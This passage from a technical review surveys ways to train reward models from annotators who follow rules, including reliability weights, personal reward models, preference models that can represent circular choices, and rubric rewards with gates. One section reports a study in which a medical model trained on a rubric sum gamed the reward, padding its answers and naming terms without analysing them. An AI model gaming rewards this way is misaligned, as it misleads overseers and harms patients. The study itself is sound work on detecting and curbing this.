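Horter and colleagues gave each label its own reliability β. A language model reads the prompt, the responses and the annotator's choice, and estimates the probability D that the choice reflects a cognitive bias such as anchoring. The label's reliability is then

β = σ(k(θ − D)),

where θ is a threshold and k sets how sharply β falls around it. The estimate concerns the chosen response, so an annotator who avoids a trap that catches most people keeps a high β.

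Suppose three labels favor a biased answer and one favors the correct answer. If all four labels have the same β, the biased answer scores higher whatever that β is. The correct answer scores higher only if its label's β is more than three times that of each other label. With θ = 0.5 and estimates of 0.9 for the biased labels and 0.1 for the correct one, k = 10 gives β values of 0.02 and 0.98, so the correct answer scores higher. With k = 2, the values are 0.31 and 0.69, and the biased answer still scores higher.

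The researchers converted about 29,000 multiple-choice test cases covering 29 biases into pairs with one correct and one biased answer. They simulated the annotators by setting how often the biased answer was preferred. After training a reward model and then a language model on these labels, they measured how often the language model answered correctly. Before training, it answered correctly 42.4% of the time.

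| Biased labels per correct label | Correct answers, β fixed at 1 | Correct answers, β set for each label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Other fixed values of β did no better when there were three biased labels for each correct one, as expected from the arithmetic. How well the method works depends on whether the judging model can recognize the bias. Compared with a fixed β, the method raised the share of correct answers by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases the model identified more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four it identified less than 55% of the time.

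The method also needs some annotators to get each kind of question right. If every label for a pair favors the biased answer, as would happen if the annotators shared a shortcut, a lower β weakens the push toward that answer but can't reverse it. The experiment didn't include choosing by length, but Horter and colleagues describe related 2024 work by Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan, who varied β with question difficulty and examined whether the reward model responded to factuality or to length.

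### Trusting, ignoring or reversing an annotator

Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, learn one reliability value for each annotator together with the reward, and allow it to be negative. The probability that annotator n prefers A to B is

σ(αₙ(r(A) − r(B))).

A positive α means the annotator's choices agree with the learned reward, and a value near zero means they carry no information about it. A negative α means they consistently oppose it, so training reverses those choices.

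In a simulated robot task with four simulated annotators, one with reversed preferences, the robot succeeded about 85% of the time. The success rate stayed near zero with a standard method that treated all annotators as equally reliable, and reached 100% when the robot was trained on the true reward.

The labels alone can't show which side is right, because reversing the sign of every score and every α leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. The method therefore starts with equal trust in all annotators and follows the majority. In a simpler simulation, it found the correct direction in all 200 runs when three annotators were reliable and one was reversed, but the wrong direction every time when one was reliable and three were reversed.

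A single reliability parameter, α, can misrepresent an annotator who follows a rule. Suppose most of the team considers all aspects of the answers, but one person always picks the shorter answer, which is better in 30 of 100 pairs. If the better answer always scores 1 point higher, the best-fitting α for this person is ln(30/70) = −0.85. Training would then treat their labels as weak evidence for the longer answer, although length may not be why the other answers were better. If the shorter answer were better in half the pairs, α would be zero and the method would ignore this person's labels, even though they apply the rule every time.

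Hosseini and colleagues warn that reversing a dissenter's labels could override a legitimate minority view. They also note that a single value can't describe an annotator whose reliability depends on the situation, as it usually does when someone labels by a rule.

### Why no single value repairs a lexicographic annotator

In the sunset example, suppose the developer already knew that the right scores were 0 for the flat but accurate answer, 1 for the friendly answer with a wrong date, and −5 for the friendly answer with dangerous advice. An annotator who ranks accuracy before clarity picks the flat answer over either friendly one.

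| The flat answer against | Correct score gap | How often the annotator picks the flat answer | Prediction with the best single β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong date | −1 | 100% | 40% |
| Dangerous advice | +5 | 100% | 88% |

β would have to be large and negative to predict the first row, and large and positive to predict the second. The best compromise, about 0.4, predicts that the annotator will usually accept the wrong date, but the annotator never does. If the developer lets the scores vary as well, training scores the flat answer above both others, and β only changes the units of the scores.

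Giving each label its own β avoids the contradiction. The judging model could mark the choice about the date as unreliable and the one about dangerous advice as reliable. But it would have to predict correctly that the date hardly matters to this user, and the developer hired annotators to make that kind of judgment.

### A reward model for each annotator

If annotators differ in what they look for, a developer who has recorded who made each choice can fit a reward model to each of them. A full model per person would need far too many labels, so low-rank methods share most of the work. They learn a small set of scoring functions from everyone's labels and describe each person by a few weights:

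rₙ(A) = wₙ₁v₁(A) + wₙ₂v₂(A) + … + wₙₖvₖ(A).

Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, cites work by Shenfeld and colleagues in which ten comparisons were enough to estimate a new person's weights.

Learning several scoring functions, with separate weights for each annotator, suits a team in which 60% always choose the shorter output and 40% always choose the one with sources. One function can measure brevity and the other sources, with each annotator giving weight to only one. This avoids fitting scores that trade brevity against sources, which no annotator on the team does.

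To choose an output, Freedman has the personal models vote on several candidates by instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first choices. In the earlier example with outputs X, Y and Z, X has 60% of first choices and wins whether or not the unpopular Z is on the ballot, whereas under Bradley-Terry training Z's presence had put Y first. Freedman chose instant runoff because near-duplicates can't change its result.

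However, each person's score still comes from a weighted sum and the Bradley-Terry formula. The method therefore again treats a veto on dangerous outputs as a finite personal penalty that enough merits can outweigh. Ten comparisons are unlikely to include a dangerous output with enough merits to reveal the mistake. An annotator who ignores small differences in error counts can still prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no personal score can reproduce. Freedman's demonstration used simulated annotators who weigh six moral values, so it doesn't show how well the method works for annotators who follow rules.

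### Preference models without a single score

Nash learning from human feedback, introduced by Munos and colleagues in 2024, replaces the score with a preference model. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) describes this model as taking two outputs and giving the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers the first. Training then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a way of answering that no other can beat more than half the time.

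The annotator with the two-error threshold prefers Y to X, Z to Y and X to Z. A preference model can represent all three preferences. Without a drift penalty, the equilibrium is to give each answer a third of the time, as in rock-paper-scissors. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that such mixing is unavoidable when no answer wins a majority against all the others. Unlike the Bradley-Terry ranking, the equal split doesn't depend on how many labels the developer collected for each pair.

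But the developer may not want it. An accurate record of circular choices doesn't show which answer is best. The trained model gives the answer with two errors as often as X, which has none, even though the annotator considers errors more important than length.

Pooling annotators' preferences can also create circles. If three equal groups rank the outputs X, Y, Z; Y, Z, X; and Z, X, Y, the majority prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, although nobody's own ranking is circular. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) cites this paradox as a reason to use Nash learning. Random mixing makes more sense here, because each group sometimes gets its favorite. But in the 60/40 team, a majority prefers X to both alternatives, so the equilibrium always outputs X and the 40% never get their choice.

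#### Putting outputs on a circle

Comparing every pair separately is slow, so the General Preference Model gives each output a position instead. In its simplest version, the positions are angles on a circle, and

P(A over B) = σ(λ sin(angle of A − angle of B)).

With X at 0°, Y at 120° and Z at 240°, each of the annotator's three choices has a sine of 0.87. At λ = 5, the model predicts each of them with 99% probability.

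A single circle can't also represent a fourth output that beats all three. The sines of the angles from that output to three evenly spaced points add up to zero, so they can't all be positive. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove that adding more circles helps but any fixed number will fail for some cycles. They therefore add an ordinary score difference to the circular part, so that an output with a high enough score beats everything in the cycle.

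To test it, they built a dataset in which three responses to each prompt formed a cycle and a fourth beat them all. The hybrid learned this pattern faster and more accurately than the version with circles alone. On RewardBench 2, where reward models mostly pick the best of four responses, its gains over Bradley-Terry were small. It scored 57.6% against 55.9% with a 2-billion-parameter model, and 71.0% against 70.1% with an 8-billion-parameter one. Only the constructed dataset is known to contain cycles, so the benchmark results don't show that the gains came from handling cycles in real annotators' labels.

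#### A large gain with an unclear cause

In *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) trained a chatbot with a General Preference Model that has three circles. They compared it with chatbots trained by other methods, using AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often GPT-4 Turbo prefers a chatbot's answers to reference answers. The figures below are adjusted for length and come from chatbots trained with 8-billion-parameter reward or preference models.

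| Training method | Bradley-Terry model | General Preference Model |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play preference optimization | 42.6% | 39.5% |
| General preference optimization | 40.4% | 39.0% |
| Online reinforcement learning | 41.9% | 56.5% |

Replacing the score made the first two methods slightly worse. The large gain in the third row came with a new training procedure, which puts the circles on a common scale and reduces the influence of any circle that starts to dominate. The preference model alone therefore doesn't explain the gain.

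The new procedure also turns each response back into one number. It averages the response's results against the others in its group, then adds up the circles. X, Y and Z would therefore tie again. The sum also still lets a good result on one circle make up for a bad result on another, which a veto would forbid.

### Writing the rule into the reward

A developer who knows which rule should apply doesn't need to infer it from annotators' choices. DeepMind's Sparrow used a separate model to detect broken rules. OpenAI's rule-based rewards method, from 2024, used a language model to check whether short statements about a response were true, such as that a refusal sounded judgmental, and added the weighted results to an ordinary reward model's score.

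Rubric-based training extends this approach to many kinds of request. Each prompt comes with a list of criteria, a language model judges whether a response meets each one, and the reward is usually a weighted sum:

reward = (total weight of the criteria met) / (total of the positive weights).

Penalties enter as negative weights.

#### How a weighted sum brings back trade-offs

If a rubric weights its criteria equally, several minor ones can outweigh the one that matters most. Suppose a user describes the symptoms of a heart attack, and the rubric has ten criteria. One is that the response tells the user to call an ambulance, and the others cover points such as explaining the symptoms and suggesting questions for a doctor. A response that meets six minor criteria but never mentions an ambulance scores 0.6, while one that tells the user to call an ambulance and meets two minor criteria scores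 0.3.

With a weight of 5 on the ambulance criterion, the first response scores 6/14 and the second 7/14, so the second correctly ranks higher. But a response that meets eight minor criteria and doesn't mention the ambulance scores 8/14 and ranks above both. As with the learned veto, only a weight greater than all the others combined (here, above 9) prevents this, and every criterion added to the list raises the weight required.

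The weights may not reflect how much each criterion affects the total score. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) shows that a judging model can separate good responses from bad more widely on some criteria than on others. If it gives good and bad responses 0.9 and 0.1 on one criterion but 0.6 and 0.4 on another, meeting the first adds four times as much to the total, even though the weights are equal. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) points out that a plain sum also ignores how criteria depend on each other, so a response could earn points for a clear dosing schedule after naming the wrong drug.

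#### Scoring higher while answering worse

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests what happens when training exploits these trade-offs. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical rubrics, using a weighted sum. They measured rubric coverage (the kind of score the training maximized) and appropriateness (how well the answers met physician-written criteria kept out of training). A different language model judged both.

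| Model | Rubric coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Grouped criteria with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 |

After training with the weighted sum, the model wrote answers four times as long as before. When told "My baby has a fever," it replied with almost 11,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which was to avoid burying the referral in verbose text. Length alone doesn't explain the drop in appropriateness, because appropriateness stayed the same when answers were cut by 42%.

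The remedy divides the rubric's criteria into two to five groups, such as those for ruling out emergencies and those for deciding where to send the patient. A response earns credit for a group only if it meets every criterion in the group and doesn't trigger a failure clause, such as one for delaying urgent care. Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness.

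The researchers also edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and recorded how each edit changed the reward. A harmless paraphrase changed it by about one point.

| Edit | Weighted sum | Grouped | Grouped with failure clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analyzing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

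The first row shows how a response can satisfy the wording of a rubric without serving its purpose. Under the weighted sum, mentioning the right term raised the score far more than deleting the most important advice lowered it.

Even when criteria are grouped, the groups' scores are still added together, so a response that fails to rule out an emergency can earn credit for good follow-up advice. Grouping also makes every criterion in a group essential, even a trivial one. Appropriateness remained well below its level before training even with grouping, although the untrained model had scored well partly by giving cautious answers that left out most of what the rubrics required. The harm from training with a weighted sum also depends on the subject. For writing and dialogue, two models judging without a rubric preferred the answers of models trained this way to those of the untrained model.

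#### Gates

A gate comes closer to a real veto. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) labels each criterion essential or additional. A response gets zero reward if it fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. Otherwise it earns the weighted sum. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), a confirmed pitfall cancels the credit for a correct answer and for the other criteria.

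Yu and colleagues trained a model to answer questions about images and compared their method with rewarding only the final answer. With three different training sets, their method raised the average score across 15 benchmarks from 76.4 to 77.7, from 76.4 to 78.1 and from 77.4 to 78.2. The method also added the rubrics themselves and exact checks of some criteria, so these gains can't be credited to the gate.

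A gate prevents trade-offs only within a single response, but training raises the average reward over many responses. Suppose a cautious style always passes the gate and gets a reward of 0.5, while a richer style gets 1 when it passes but gives dangerous advice one time in ten and gets 0 for it. The richer style averages 0.9, so training favors it. A developer who wants dangerous advice to be rarer than that has to limit its frequency separately.

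### People who label with a rubric

In all of these methods, a language model applies the criteria. In *LEGALREWARDBENCH*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead had people apply criteria to build a test of reward models for Chinese legal tasks.

1. Annotators with legal training wrote a rubric for each question from a reference answer.
2. Software or a language model scored about 30 models' responses against the rubric.
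3. The researchers paired responses whose scores were clearly different.
4. Five master's students in law chose the better response in each pair, and the researchers kept only the pairs on which the student agreed with the automatic score.

The students' guidelines closely resemble a lexicographic rule. Students first compare the two responses on the rubric. If the responses are similar on the rubric but one has a clear quality problem, such as a serious professional error, they may decide based on that problem. They compare the reasoning behind the answers only if the final answers are close in quality.

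When annotators compare rubric scores first, a serious error that the rubric doesn't mention counts only if the scores are similar. A response could cite an invented court case and still win by covering more of the listed points. Because "similar" means that two responses' scores differ by less than some threshold, a student who follows the guidelines perfectly can also prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

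In a blind second check of 5% of the pairs, people agreed with each other 79% of the time. The researchers attribute this to the rubrics, but they had no comparison group without rubrics and had already removed the pairs on which a student and the automatic score disagreed. Agreement was highest, at 96%, on writing tasks, where the guidelines also gave students a language model's explanation of its scores.

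Rubrics written by the judging models didn't reliably help. When the models wrote a rubric before comparing the responses, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 74.6% to 75.9%, Claude Opus 4.7's fell from 86.9% to 86.0%, and Kimi K2.5's fell from 80.7% to 71.8%. The researchers suggest that such rubrics tend to list generic virtues like clarity and miss the legal issue. Giving the models the reference answer improved all five models tested.

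### Collecting more than a choice

A forced choice omits much of the information a developer would need to recognize an annotator's rule. Ties, strength of preference and reasons could each supply part of that information.

Letting annotators mark ties can show what they ignore. When the 60/40 team compares a short output with a long one and neither has sources, the short one gets 80% of the votes if annotators must pick a side. If they can mark a tie, 60% choose the short output and 40% mark a tie. If each label is recorded with the annotator's name, the developer would see the same people mark a tie every time length is the only difference, which careless annotators wouldn't do. The developer has to keep ties as a separate answer, because counting each one as half a vote for each side gives the short output 80% again.

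RewardBench 2 includes a related test of whether reward models treat equally correct answers alike. Huang and colleagues' hybrid scored 74.5% on it with the larger model, against 73.5% for Bradley-Terry. These percentages are consistent with a test of 102 items, in which case the difference is one item. The test measures how models score answers, not whether annotators' ties improve training.

Asking annotators how strongly they prefer a response could restore the information that a lexicographic rule removes. An annotator might mark the preferred response "slightly better" when the other has a wrong date and "much better" when the other gives dangerous advice. The developer could then train toward a small reward gap in the first case and a large one in the second. This works only if annotators report how serious the difference is. Someone who instead reports how sure they are that the rule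 applies would answer "much better" both times.

Asking annotators for reasons would help most if the question is about the rule they used, since a reason such as "more accurate" fits both a veto and careful weighing. After a rejection, the developer would learn more by asking whether anything could have made up for the defect. The developer could check the answer by adding merits to the rejected output and asking the annotator to judge it again. If the annotator still rejects it, the defect belongs in a gate rather than a weighted sum.

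None of the experiments described here tests whether information about ties, preference strength or annotators' reasons improves a reward model when annotators follow rules. The evidence for the other remedies is also mostly indirect.

| Rule | Method that could handle it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Lexicographic, few yes-or-no features | Personal reward model with very unequal weights | No test with annotators known to use this rule |
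| Lexicographic, ignoring small differences | Separate scores in order of priority | Simulated doctor and liver allocation; no test on chatbot answers |
| Any rule that leads to circular choices | Preference model without a single score | Constructed cycles; no test on annotators' own cycles |
| Veto | Separate judgment with a gate | Language-model judges only; no test of annotators' vetoes |
| Checklist | Weighted sum of criteria | Medical training rewarded criteria met in letter only |
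| Longer answer, or another shared shortcut | Lower reliability for suspect labels | Simulated cognitive biases; no direct test on choosing by length |
| Different rules within a team | Personal reward models and a vote | Simulated annotators who weigh values; no test with rules |
| Consistently choosing the worse output | Reliability that can be negative | Simulated annotators; requires a reliable majority |
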